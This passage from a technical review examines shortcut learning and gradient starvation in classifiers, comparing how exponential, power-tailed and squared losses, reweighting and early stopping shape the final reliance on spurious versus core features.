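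Comparing the inner products with 1 is stricter than necessary, because rescaling the inputs would change the result. The relevant comparison is between the coupling and an example's effect on its own margin. The squared length of an input here is about 399, so a single pair is only moderately coupled. But the combined coupling is not a small perturbation. About 900 of the 1,000 examples have a shortcut that agrees with the label, and if all examples have the same gradient weight, the others together raise the margin of one of these 900 about 200 times as much as it does itself.

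The decomposition also fails to isolate the core feature in this task, because the core feature has about the same sum of squares over the training set as each noise input. Singular vectors cannot cleanly separate one direction from many others of similar strength, so they mix the core feature with noise.

Even so, training with the penalty on squared logits that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from their theory reached 100% test accuracy on this task, while plain cross-entropy did worse than chance. They had argued that the penalty removes Q from the equation for α whatever the coupling. That cancellation requires at least as many parameters as examples, but this model has 300 parameters for 1,000 examples. The penalty must therefore work here for another reason, and Puli and colleagues attribute its success to a pull towards equal margins. Their result doesn't contradict Theorem 2, but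 it means that the penalty's success is weak evidence that starvation, in the theorem's sense, was the problem.

### End points and the course of training

Neither the definition nor the theorem describes how a network learns over time. Pezeshki and colleagues do write down a differential equation,

dα/dt = η(log((1 − α)/α) − Qα/c)

with η as the learning rate, but it describes gradient ascent on the dual variables. Ordinary training changes θ instead. In the linear regime, it changes the responses at the rate

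dzⱼ/dt = sⱼ² Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ g(mᵢ) − czⱼ

The two processes end at the same point but can take very different routes. In the numerical example with s₁ = 6, ordinary training starts with margins of zero, where both gradient weights are one half, and the margins rise to 4.8 and 4.0. If the dual process starts from the same gradient weights, the corresponding parameters give margins of 199 and 154, which then have to fall. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that only the end points must match, and their plots show the different routes. Şirin and colleagues note that the theory does not explicitly show gradients diminishing over the iterations, which is what the name "starvation" suggests.

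The factor sⱼ² in the equation for ordinary training gives strong features a head start under any loss. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) calls this kind of imbalance "gradient starvation". It shows that if the loss curves much more steeply along directions that represent syntax than along those that represent meaning, the syntactic directions initially receive most of the gradient. Its calculation treats the loss as quadratic, so learning in one of these directions does not slow learning in another, and the result does not extend Theorem 2.

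Training does follow a dual path in at least one setting. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) studies an optimizer that gives all the singular values of each gradient matrix the same size. Under this optimizer, the examples' normalized gradient weights move exactly as they would if a known algorithm, exponentiated gradient, were applied to the dual of finding the classifier whose smallest margin is largest for a given size of weights. The dual path gives both the final direction and the speed of convergence. The result does not carry over to the equation for dα/dt above, because it concerns a different optimizer.

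In the model of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which does follow ordinary training, saturation slows the learning of the rare feature as the network learns the common one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) also analyses training without linearizing the network. The network has two layers, both trained by stochastic gradient descent on logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. Each input is a list of d values of ±1. The label depends on whether the first two values agree (the XOR relation), so neither value predicts it alone. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label in most examples.

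The network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially while the margins are still small, so saturation cannot explain why the shortcut gets ahead. LaBonte and Muthukumar also cite an earlier analysis that found that networks learn shortcuts early under squared loss. Later, the majority of examples reach large margins, which slows all further learning. The shortcut continues to grow slowly, and the XOR feature remains suppressed. If the minority becomes rare enough as d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the minority, even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

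In this model, the network learns the shortcut faster because it is simpler, and saturation then helps preserve that lead. The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, so it proves that the XOR feature is delayed but not that it is permanently suppressed. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR when the minority remains a fixed fraction of the data. The network also retains the shortcut, and separate groups of hidden units represent the two features.

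## What do exponential and polynomial tails leave of a secondary feature at the end of training?

The XOR analysis covers a limited number of training steps, so it cannot show whether a suppressed feature recovers with more training. Mathematicians have worked out where gradient descent ends up for linear classifiers, and the result depends on the tail of the loss.

Their results mostly concern separable data, meaning that at least one linear classifier gets every training example right. Doubling all of such a classifier's weights doubles every margin. If the loss keeps falling as margins grow, no such classifier minimizes it, and the weights grow without limit. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weight vector (the ratios between the weights), so a secondary feature's effect on them depends on how its weight compares with the others in the limit.

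### Exponential tails maximize the smallest margin

Suppose the weight vector settles into some direction while it keeps growing. All margins then grow in proportion. With an exponential tail, only the examples with the smallest margin, known as support vectors, still contribute to the gradient late in training. The starting point becomes negligible as the weights grow, so the direction of the weight vector must itself be a sum of support vectors:

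ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless example i has the smallest margin

Here sᵢ is the vector of signed features of example i. This condition identifies the maximum-margin solution, the separating classifier whose smallest margin is largest for a given weight norm.

Soudry and colleagues turned this sketch into a theorem for every loss with an exponential tail, including the logistic loss. For any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, the weights after t steps are

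w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, scaled so that its smallest margin is 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w(t) and that of ŵ shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that distance means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

Convergence is this slow because the gradients shrink. Nacson and colleagues showed that, under the exponential loss, dividing each step by the size of the gradient improves the margin's convergence rate from 1/log t to log t/√t. The classifier still converges to the maximum-margin solution, so the slowdown caused by saturation is easy to undo without changing which features the classifier finally relies on. Saturation also gives examples with small margins nearly all of the gradient, and a larger step size does not change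 this.

### Power tails give every example a say

Ji and colleagues proved a result that holds for any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero. As the weight norm grows, gradient descent and the regularized minimum, which is the lowest-loss classifier of a given norm, tend to the same direction if either tends to one. We can therefore find the direction that training tends to by studying the minimum, which is easier than studying training itself.

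With a power tail m^(−a), the relative importance of the examples stays the same however large the weights become, so no example drops out. Wang and colleagues used this to show that the limit is the direction that minimizes

Σᵢ qᵢ/mᵢ^a

among all weight vectors of length 1 that classify every example correctly. The number qᵢ is the weight that example i has in the training loss, and in ordinary training all the qᵢ are equal. Neither the starting point nor the shape of the loss at small margins affects the limit.

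Copying an example ten times leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged, because the smallest margin stays the same, but it changes the power-tail limit. As a increases, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the sum and the limit approaches the maximum-margin solution. Nacson and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, any tail that falls faster than every power of the margin leads to the maximum margin, while power tails in general do not.

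Ji and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer exponential tails. They constructed datasets of n examples on which the maximum margin stays constant as n grows, while the margin reached with a power tail shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(a+1)). They also constructed a convex, decreasing loss that switches between e^(−m) and 1/m infinitely often, so the best classifier's direction never converges.

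Heavy tails also have weaker guarantees on ordinary test data. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (Schliserman and Koren, 2025) bounds the expected test loss. For a fixed number of classes and T steps on at least T examples, the bound falls roughly as 1/T for an exponential tail and as T^(−a/(a+2)) for a power tail, which is T^(−1/3) when a = 1. The weaker bound does not imply that the classifier makes more mistakes, because a power tail assigns a higher loss to the same large margin.

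### Two small datasets with opposite outcomes

In the first dataset, 95% of the examples have signed features (3, 1) and 5% have (1, 0). The dominant feature appears in every example but is weaker in the small group, and the secondary feature appears only in the large group. The margins are 3w₁ + w₂ in the large group and w₁ in the small one.

The smallest margin is w₁ for any positive weights, and the secondary feature cannot raise it. The maximum-margin direction is therefore (1, 0), and under an exponential tail the ratio w₂/w₁ tends to zero. With a power tail and a = 1, the limit minimizes 0.95/(3w₁ + w₂) + 0.05/w₁, and the ratio r = w₂/w₁ satisfies

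r = 19/(57 + (3 + r)²)

which gives r = 0.28. The large group still contributes to the gradient late in training, and its examples contain the secondary feature. Squared loss ends at a ratio of −2. Its minimum has a margin of exactly 1 on both groups, which requires w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, so the classifier uses the secondary feature in reverse, to cancel excess margin on the large group.

The secondary feature keeps some weight here under the exponential loss. When training starts from zero weights and takes tiny steps, w₂ rises to 0.60 and stops, while w₁ grows like log t. If the learning rate is 1 and the loss is averaged over the examples, the ratio w₂/w₁ falls to 0.06 after about 440,000 units of time and would take about 10^27 units to reach 0.01. Under the power tail, both weights keep growing in proportion to the cube root of time.

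The classifier learns the secondary feature under either loss. Since w₂ is positive, an input that contains only this feature gets the correct class. When the two features disagree, the power tail eventually lets the secondary feature determine the class if it is more than 3.6 times as strong in the input as the dominant one. With the exponential loss, it must be about 17 times as strong when the ratio is 0.06, and this threshold rises without limit as the secondary feature loses its share of the prediction.

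In the second dataset, 95% of the examples have signed features (1, 1) and 5% have (−1, 1). Feature 1 is a shortcut that predicts the wrong label for the 5% group, and feature 2 is a core feature that always predicts the right label. The margins are w₂ + w₁ and w₂ − w₁, so any weight on the shortcut lowers the smallest margin. The maximum-margin direction is (0, 1), which puts no weight on the shortcut. Training with squared loss ends there too, because (0, 1) gives every example a margin of 1.

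The power tail does not remove the shortcut. In the limit, the ratio of the large group's margin to the small group's is 19^(1/(a+2)), where 19 is the ratio of the group sizes. For a = 1, the margin ratio is 2.7 and the direction is about (0.41, 0.91). Even for a = 10, the direction is (0.12, 0.99).

| Loss | First dataset: secondary weight divided by dominant weight | Second dataset: direction (shortcut, core) |
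|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Power tail, a = 1 | 0.28 | (0.41, 0.91) |
| Power tail, a = 10 | 0.0001 | (0.12, 0.99) |
| Squared | −2 | (0, 1) |
| Power tail, a = 1, both groups weighted equally | 0.08 | (0, 1) |

A heavier tail gives more influence to examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin. In the first dataset, those examples contain the secondary feature, so the heavier tail preserves it. In the second, the shortcut works on those examples, so the heavier tail preserves the shortcut instead. Giving the two groups equal total weight removes the shortcut from the second classifier but undoes most of the secondary feature's gain in the first. Whether a heavy tail helps therefore depends on where the useful feature occurs, which someone training a network often doesn't know.

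### How far training has to go

Training can take a very long time to approach these end points. In the second dataset, the two margins grow independently, at the rate 1.9g(m) for the large group and 0.1g(m) for the small group. Under the exponential loss, they reach log(1 + 1.9t) and log(1 + 0.1t) after time t. The shortcut's weight is half the difference between them, so it rises toward ½ log 19, or about 1.47, and never falls. The classifier stops relying on the shortcut only in the sense that the core weight outgrows the shortcut's weight, and this is slow because the core weight grows logarithmically.

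The table tracks the shortcut's weight as a fraction of the core feature's weight under the exponential loss and the power-tailed loss (1 + m)^(−1).

| Training time | Exponential loss | Power tail, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.45 |

Training with the exponential loss passes the power tail's final ratio at time 42, when the training loss is still about 0.02. In the first dataset, it passes the power tail's final ratio of 0.28 at a loss of about 0.012. In both cases, training to the end with the power tail gives the same balance between the features as stopping early with the exponential loss. An experiment that compares the two losses at a single stopping point may therefore mostly measure how far each run has progressed.

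Recent work suggests that most of the turning towards the maximum-margin direction happens early. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proves that, under the exponential loss, partial alignment arrives much sooner than the asymptotic rate implies. Alignment here is the cosine of the angle between the current direction and the maximum-margin one. The guarantee typically extends only to a cosine of about √γ, where γ is the maximum margin for inputs of length at most 1 and weights of length 1. A classifier can also have a high cosine and still rely considerably on a shortcut. In the second dataset, the cosine is already 0.94 at time 100, when the shortcut's weight is still more than a third of the core feature's.

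### A shortcut that survives complete training

The second dataset, on which the exponential tail looks safe given enough training, has only two features. The linear experiment by Puli and colleagues, in which the model overfitted the hard examples, also has 298 inputs of pure noise. They tested the model on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, compared with 90% in training. After 50,000 passes through the training data, its training loss was around 10^(−9), but its test accuracy was below 40%.

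The model had fitted its training data almost completely, and more or larger steps would have carried it further towards the maximum-margin solution. That solution can itself depend on the shortcut, so a lack of remaining gradient does not explain this result.

In the formula ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ, the core feature has a signed value of 1 on every example, so its weight is the sum of all the αᵢ. The shortcut has a signed value of 10 where it agrees with the label and −10 on the hard examples, where it disagrees. Its weight is therefore 10 times the difference between the αᵢ totals of the two groups, and its effect on the logit is 10 times that weight. The examples where the shortcut agrees with the label need to supply only slightly more than half of the sum of the αᵢ, anything above 50.5%, for the shortcut to affect the logit more than the core feature does. Without noise inputs, maximizing the margin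 balances the two groups exactly, so the shortcut gets no weight. With noise inputs, the classifier can fit part of each hard example through that example's own noise, so the two groups no longer have to balance.

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes this precise for n training examples, k of them hard, with d input dimensions. It requires k to be less than n/10, d to be at least C₁·k·log(3n), and the shortcut's scale B to exceed C₂√(d/k), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut then contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's output than the core feature does. The classifier therefore does no better than chance on new hard examples, because their noise is unrelated to the noise it fitted.

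The proof compares norms. If every margin has to be at least 1, the maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights. One candidate uses the shortcut for the easy examples and noise for the hard ones:

- It sets the noise weights to γ times the sum of the hard examples' signed noise vectors.
- This raises each hard example's margin by about γd, because its own noise vector has a squared length of about d.
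- It shifts the other examples' margins by only about γ√(kd), because independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular.

With γ close to 2/d, the noise adds about 2 to each hard example's margin, enough to overcome the −1 from the shortcut. The squared norm of this classifier is about 4k/d + 1/B². When d is much larger than k, any classifier that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut has a squared norm of at least about 10k/d, so it cannot be the maximum-margin solution. Adding noise inputs reduces the norm needed to memorize the hard examples, as does enlarging the shortcut for the easy ones.

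The theorem does not cover the experiment that motivated it. In the proof, C₁ is about 5.6 million, so 100 hard examples among 1,000 would require more than four billion inputs. With only 300 inputs, the classifier constructed in the proof has a squared norm of about 1.34, while a classifier that uses only the core feature has a squared norm of 1. A corollary extends the theorem to models with fewer inputs than examples, but with this constant, it requires over a hundred million examples to allow even one hard example. The constants are probably far from the best possible. For now, the experiment provides the evidence that the effect occurs at ordinary sizes, and the theorem supplies a mechanism.

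Weight decay did little to help. In a version with 800 inputs, Puli and colleagues found that a penalty with a coefficient of 10^(−8) raised test accuracy to about 50%. Smaller penalties made no difference, and larger ones gave lower accuracy than no penalty. They argue that a large input needs only a small weight, so a tight limit on the weights favours the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues leave open whether power-tailed losses have the same problem, but the arithmetic above gives some reason to expect that they do. When training starts from zero, any loss that depends only on margins produces weights of the form Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ, where αᵢ is now the total push from example i so far. A power tail would also keep the shortcut below the core feature only if the two groups' totals stayed within one percentage point of each other. In the second small dataset, the larger group pulled ahead under a power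 tail even without noise. Puli and colleagues turn instead to losses that enforce uniform margins.

### Heavy tails with reweighted examples

Equal group weights removed the shortcut under the power tail, so combining them with a power-tailed loss is a natural remedy when the groups are known. Under an exponential tail, reweighting has no lasting effect. Wang and colleagues explain this for whole-number weights: giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies do not change the maximum-margin solution. In the second dataset, equal group weights would change the shortcut's final weight from 1.47 to zero, which affects the classifier at any finite time but matters less as the core weight grows.

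Reweighting can also fail under squared loss. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that a linear model trained with squared loss converges to the same parameters whatever the weights, if the examples' inputs are linearly independent and the training error goes to zero. They also trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, and it converged to the same parameters with and without reweighting.

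Under a power tail, the weights qᵢ do affect the final direction. Wang and colleagues proved that this can improve predictions on new data for a linear classifier with far more inputs than examples, when one class is τ times as common as the other. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least one in eight test examples drawn equally from both classes. Training with the a = 1 power tail brings the error towards zero as the problem grows, if the class centres are far enough from the origin and each rare example has a weight of about τ³.

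The cube is surprising because a weight of τ would already balance the classes in the loss. It arises because examples in such high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each one mostly raises its own margin. As that margin rises, the example's gradient weight falls, so multiplying its weight in the loss by q increases its total contribution to the classifier only by a factor of q^(1/3). The rare class therefore needs weights of τ³ to contribute as much as the common one. In the second small dataset, all the examples in a group are identical and raise one another's margins, so ordinary balancing is enough.

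For neural networks, Wang and colleagues used a loss that is logistic up to margin 1 and falls as 1/m for larger margins m. One task was to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set. The other was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. They used 2% of CelebA's training images, which gave between 33 and 1,446 images for each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. They trained all networks without regularization until they classified every training image correctly. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, on test sets with equal numbers of images from each group.

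| Task | Weights on the examples | Cross-entropy | Power tail, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | None | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Cats and dogs | Balancing | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Cats and dogs | Balancing, raised to the power 1.5 | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Hair colour | None | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Hair colour | Balancing | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Hair colour | Balancing, squared | 78.7% | 82.7% |

The pattern matches the linear theory well. Weights improved the results with the power-tailed loss but did not help with cross-entropy, and exaggerated weights worked better than balancing ones. Without weights, the power-tailed loss did worse than cross-entropy on both tasks, as expected if its tail gives large groups more influence. However, the networks violate the theory's assumptions, and accuracy on balanced groups is only indirect evidence about which features a network uses.

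On the portraits, early stopping was at least as effective as the power tail. When Wang and colleagues kept the network from the point in training where it did best on validation images, cross-entropy with balancing weights rose from 79.3% to 84.9%, which is more than the power tail achieved at the end of training with any weighting in the table. With squared weights and early stopping, the two losses reached 85.1% and 85.9%, a difference within the noise. On cats and dogs, the power tail kept a lead of one to two points after early stopping.

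Another way to make groups matter under an exponential tail is to multiply the logits by a different factor for each group. Adding a constant to the logit does not work in the long run, because e^(−(m+c)) is e^(−m) times a constant, which is equivalent to reweighting. A multiplier changes how fast each group's gradient fades, so its effect lasts to the end of training. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) proves for a linear model that suitable multipliers can make the worst group's error exponentially small as the model grows, even with strong shortcuts and very unequal groups. With additive corrections alone, the error does not vanish when the groups are unequal and the shortcut is strong.

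Wang and colleagues tuned both their loss and this method, then compared them on the portraits. The power tail reached a worst-group accuracy of 53.3% and the multipliers 51.3%, against 43.1% for cross-entropy with or without balancing weights. Training that repeatedly shifts weight to the group with the highest current loss raised cross-entropy to 60.4% and the power tail to 66.5%. Ordinary cross-entropy reached the highest accuracy, 72.1%, when they discarded training images until all four groups were the same size, though the standard error was 8.6 points.

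## Does squared loss avoid the suppression?

Squared loss removes the effect behind Theorem 2, because its gradient weight falls linearly and never flattens out. It eliminates starvation, as *Gradient Starvation* defines it, for any number of features and any amount of coupling. But this result covers only the features of that theory, which are singular vectors. These are also called modes, which helps distinguish them from the cues a person would name.

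### Each mode is a separate problem

In the linearized network, where mᵢ = Σⱼ Uᵢⱼzⱼ, training with squared loss and weight decay minimizes

½ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)² + (c/2)‖θ‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, so this equals, apart from a constant,

½ Σⱼ [(zⱼ − uⱼ)² + c·zⱼ²/sⱼ²], where uⱼ = Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ

The number uⱼ adds up mode j over all the examples, counting it as negative where it points to the wrong class. Each response zⱼ now appears only in its own term, so each has its own minimum:

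zⱼ* = uⱼ · sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + c)

The strength of mode 1 does not appear in z₂*, so dz₂*/d(s₁²) is exactly zero. In the earlier numerical example, with coupling entries of 0.8 and 0.6, the secondary response under squared loss is 0.195 whether the dominant strength is 2, 4 or 6. Under cross-entropy it fell from 0.53 to 0.36. The response is smaller under squared loss because the training target is a margin of 1. However, the squared-loss response stays at 14% of the dominant response, while under cross-entropy it drops to 6%.

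The modes are also independent during training. Each response approaches its final value exponentially at the rate sⱼ² + c, so a mode of strength 6 is learned about nine times as fast as one of strength 2, without slowing the weaker mode down. *Gradient Starvation* lists several earlier studies that split training into independent directions like this and notes that most of them assumed squared loss.

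### Cues that share a mode still compete

Suppose every example has signed features (a, 1), which gives the dataset a single mode, as with (2, 1) before. Training from zero with squared loss and no weight decay gives the second cue a weight of 1/(a² + 1). That weight is 1 if the first cue is absent, 0.5 if the two are equally strong, 0.2 if a = 2 and about 0.04 if a = 5. The model learns less about the second cue as the first gets stronger, but this does not count as starvation because the dataset has only one mode.

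For any two cues in a linear model, with the loss averaged over the examples, the second weight changes at the rate

w₂′ = avg(s₂) − w₁·avg(s₁s₂) − w₂·avg(s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the signed features. The middle term is what the first cue takes away. It is positive whenever w₁ is positive and both cues point to the correct class on every example, and it grows with w₁. Once the first cue brings the margins to 1, learning about the second stops, as in blocking. The stop is more abrupt than under cross-entropy, which still leaves a gradient weight of 0.27 at margin 1.

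### Squared loss favours consistent cues

Setting these rates to zero for all the cues gives the final weights. Let μ be the vector of average signed features, and let Cov be their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary around those averages and how they vary together. The condition for the minimum is

Cov·w = (1 − μ·w)·μ, so w is proportional to Cov⁻¹μ

If the two classes mirror each other, μ is half the difference between the class means and Cov is the covariance within each class. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant. If the cues vary independently within each class, the weight of cue j is proportional to μⱼ/σⱼ², where σⱼ² is the cue's within-class variance, and its contribution to the average margin is proportional to μⱼ²/σⱼ². Multiplying a cue by ten leaves this contribution unchanged. A cue's scale affects how fast squared loss learns it, but its final contribution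 depends on how consistent it is.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a formula of the same form for data in which the shortcut and label always agree. It separates the difference between the class means into a core part and a shortcut part. The classifier's alignment with the shortcut then contains a term that is always positive. The classifier typically does worst on the groups missing from training, in which the shortcut and label disagree.

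Squared loss can make a classifier rely heavily on a consistent shortcut, as a small example shows. Suppose the shortcut's signed value is spread evenly between 0.09 and 0.11, and an independent core feature's between 0.5 and 1.5. Either feature alone classifies every example correctly. The shortcut has mean 0.1 and variance 0.000033, which gives μ²/σ² = 300. The core feature has mean 1 and variance 0.083, which gives 12. The classifier that minimizes squared loss therefore gets 300/312, or about 96%, of its average prediction from the shortcut. A classifier that relied on the core feature would have margins from 0.5 to 1.5, and squared loss penalizes deviations on both sides of 1.

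The maximum-margin solution depends only on the hardest examples, where both features are weakest. With enough data, its weights are proportional to (0.09, 0.5), and the shortcut supplies about 2% of the average prediction. If the shortcut pointed to the wrong class on every test example, the maximum-margin classifier would still get all of them right, and the squared-loss classifier would get all of them wrong.

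Reaching the 96% takes a long time. The table shows gradient descent on the averaged squared loss, starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 1.

| Training time | Shortcut's share of the average prediction | Accuracy if the shortcut is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 100% |
| 100 | 9% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0% |

The data have two modes. The strong mode lies almost entirely along the core feature, and the weak mode is the shortcut minus a little of the core feature. Under squared loss, the model learns the strong mode within a few units of time and the weak mode in over a thousand. As the weak mode grows, the weight on the core feature falls from about 0.91 to 0.04, so the shortcut replaces the core feature even though the two modes never interfere with each other. Under cross-entropy, if training starts from zero, the shortcut's share stays below 2%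 throughout.

Weight decay has much the same effect as stopping early. It adds c to every variance in the formula, which matters little for the core feature but a lot for a shortcut with a variance of 0.000033. With c = 0.001 the shortcut's share is 45%, and with c = 0.01 it is 9%.

The linear experiment by Puli and colleagues has the opposite structure. The core feature's signed value is always 1, while the shortcut's sign varies between examples. A weight of 1 on the core feature and zero on everything else gives every example a margin of 1, so the squared loss is zero. With 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, no other weights achieve this. Because the core feature is the consistent one here, minimizing squared loss solves the task that training with cross-entropy failed to solve.

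Squared loss can give weights of the wrong sign to cues that vary together within a class, which is why it produced a ratio of −2 in the first small dataset of the previous section.

### Large clusters and noisy ones

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) is the most direct study of shortcuts under squared loss. The data form round Gaussian clusters, where cluster k has centre μₖ and holds a fraction πₖ of the examples. Most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and a few belong to clusters in which it does not. The model is linear, and each feature is the inner product of the input with a fixed direction.

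They first show that the model learns a direction at rate v + a, where v is the average variance within the clusters and a measures how much of the data's weight lies along that direction. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, a is πₖ‖μₖ‖² for the direction of cluster k. The model therefore learns the directions of large clusters first.

The second result concerns the end of training. If the clusters hardly overlap and their centres are perpendicular, the direction of cluster k contributes

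πₖ‖μₖ‖²/(v + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

to the margin at the centre of that cluster. Suppose there are two large clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two small ones with 2.5% each, all with centres at distance 1 from the origin. With no variance inside the clusters, all four contributions are 1, and cluster size has no effect on the result. With v = 0.01 the contributions are 0.98 for the large clusters and 0.71 for the small ones, and with v = 0.1 they are 0.83 and 0.20. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small nonlinear network on four clusters in the plane. Changing the cluster sizes moved the decision boundary only when the clusters were spread out.

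This expression has the same form as the factor s²/(s² + c) from the calculation by modes, with the variance v in place of weight decay. Noise in the inputs acts as a penalty on the weights, and it shrinks directions with few examples the most. So the small clusters' directions are weak because they have few examples and the inputs are noisy. In this special case, the large clusters do not suppress them. If the large clusters' centres moved further out, the small clusters' contributions would stay the same.

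A longer mean vector speeds up learning but can lower the final weight wₖ, which Lim and colleagues count as a limitation. The conflict is milder than it looks, because the lower weight multiplies a larger input and the contribution to the margin always rises with ‖μₖ‖.

They are responding to Puli and colleagues, who attributed shortcut learning to cross-entropy's bias towards the maximum-margin solution. Squared loss lacks this bias because it keeps margins near 1, but the larger clusters still dominate the classifier. Maximum-margin bias therefore cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the shortcut learning under cross-entropy comes from that bias.

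Puli and colleagues objected that in earlier theories the best possible predictor would also use the shortcut, so those theories could not explain why a network relies on a shortcut when a perfect alternative exists. The same objection applies to the Gaussian clusters, which always overlap a little. Where they overlap, even an ideal classifier would take into account which cluster is larger. The example with two evenly spread features avoids this objection, because the core feature there is perfect and a classifier trained with squared loss still relies on the shortcut.

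### Comparisons on images

Lim and colleagues also trained networks on images with cross-entropy and with squared loss. In Colored-MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and the colour matches the label in 95% of training images but only half of test images. A small two-layer network reached about 92% test accuracy under either loss, compared with over 98% when trained on the original digits. On photographs, a larger network pre-trained on ImageNet reached about 82% accuracy on Waterbirds and 95.1% on the hair-colour task from CelebA under both losses.

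They also measured how closely the true labels and a "shortcut label" align with the directions the network learns fastest. On average, the shortcut label aligned more closely on all four datasets and under both losses. On Waterbirds under cross-entropy, however, the difference of 0.015 was smaller than its spread of 0.045 across five runs.

For the photographs, Lim and colleagues built these shortcut labels from the trained networks' own test predictions, giving each group the class that the network predicted for most of its members. The networks' predictions agreed slightly better with the shortcut labels than with the true ones, partly because the shortcut labels were built from those predictions.

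The nearly equal accuracies are good evidence that squared loss does not remove shortcut learning, but weak evidence that the two losses produce equal reliance on the shortcut, because an average can hide large differences between groups. According to *Gradient Starvation*, blond men make up only 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so a network could misclassify most of them and still score 95%. Lim and colleagues report predictions by group for only one set of runs, in which the network recognized 93% of waterbirds on water but 47% of those on land. Comparing worst-group accuracy under the two losses would be more informative.

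Pre-training made a clearer difference than the loss. On pictures of dogs and cats in which fur colour matched the label 95% of the time, a network trained from scratch with cross-entropy relied mostly on colour. A network pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied mostly on species.

Researchers have compared the two losses much more often on ordinary benchmarks. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) summarizes two such studies. In 2002, Ryan Rifkin compared squared loss with the hinge loss on a wide range of problems and found that they performed essentially equally well. Hui and Belkin later compared squared loss with cross-entropy on modern networks and several kinds of data. The results were generally close, with squared loss ahead on most classification tasks. These scores show that squared loss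 is a practical alternative, but they don't show which cues it leads a network to use, because a shortcut that works in training also works at test time in such benchmarks.

In theory, a very flexible network with plenty of data should also give similar results under both losses. Let η be the probability that an input belongs to class +1. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) notes that the best possible logit under cross-entropy is log(η/(1 − η)). Under squared loss it is 2η − 1. Both are positive exactly when η is above one half, so both assign every input to the same class. The losses can lead to different classes only when the model is too limited to reach these logits, when training stops early, or when the data leave η undetermined for some inputs. The last case is typical of shortcuts, because training data may contain few or no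 examples in which the shortcut and the core feature disagree.

### When both losses end at the same classifier

If a linear model has far more input dimensions than training examples, squared loss and cross-entropy can end at the same classifier. Many weight vectors then give every example a margin of exactly 1, and gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero, finds the shortest of them. This solution has the form Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ, like cross-entropy's maximum-margin solution, but its αᵢ can have either sign. αᵢ is negative when training had to push example i's margin back down to 1. The maximum-margin solution allows margins above 1, so its αᵢ are never negative. If all the αᵢ for squared loss are positive, the two solutions coincide and every training example is a support vector.

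Muthukumar and colleagues proved that this happens with high probability if the d inputs are independent Gaussian variables of equal variance and d exceeds 10n ln n + n − 1, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about 70,000 inputs. In *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) found that the exact threshold is 2n ln n, or about 13,800 inputs for 1,000 examples. They saw the same transition in simulations with many other distributions. They also proved that the solutions are extremely unlikely to coincide if the number of inputs grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

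These theorems assume fixed labels that have no relation to the inputs. *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis, 2021) extended the result to more than two classes and to data in which each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. It also showed that the two losses give equal accuracy under neural collapse, a state seen late in the training of deep networks, in which the last layer represents all the examples of a class by nearly the same point. That result covers only the final linear layer, so the two losses could still have led the earlier layers to learn different features.

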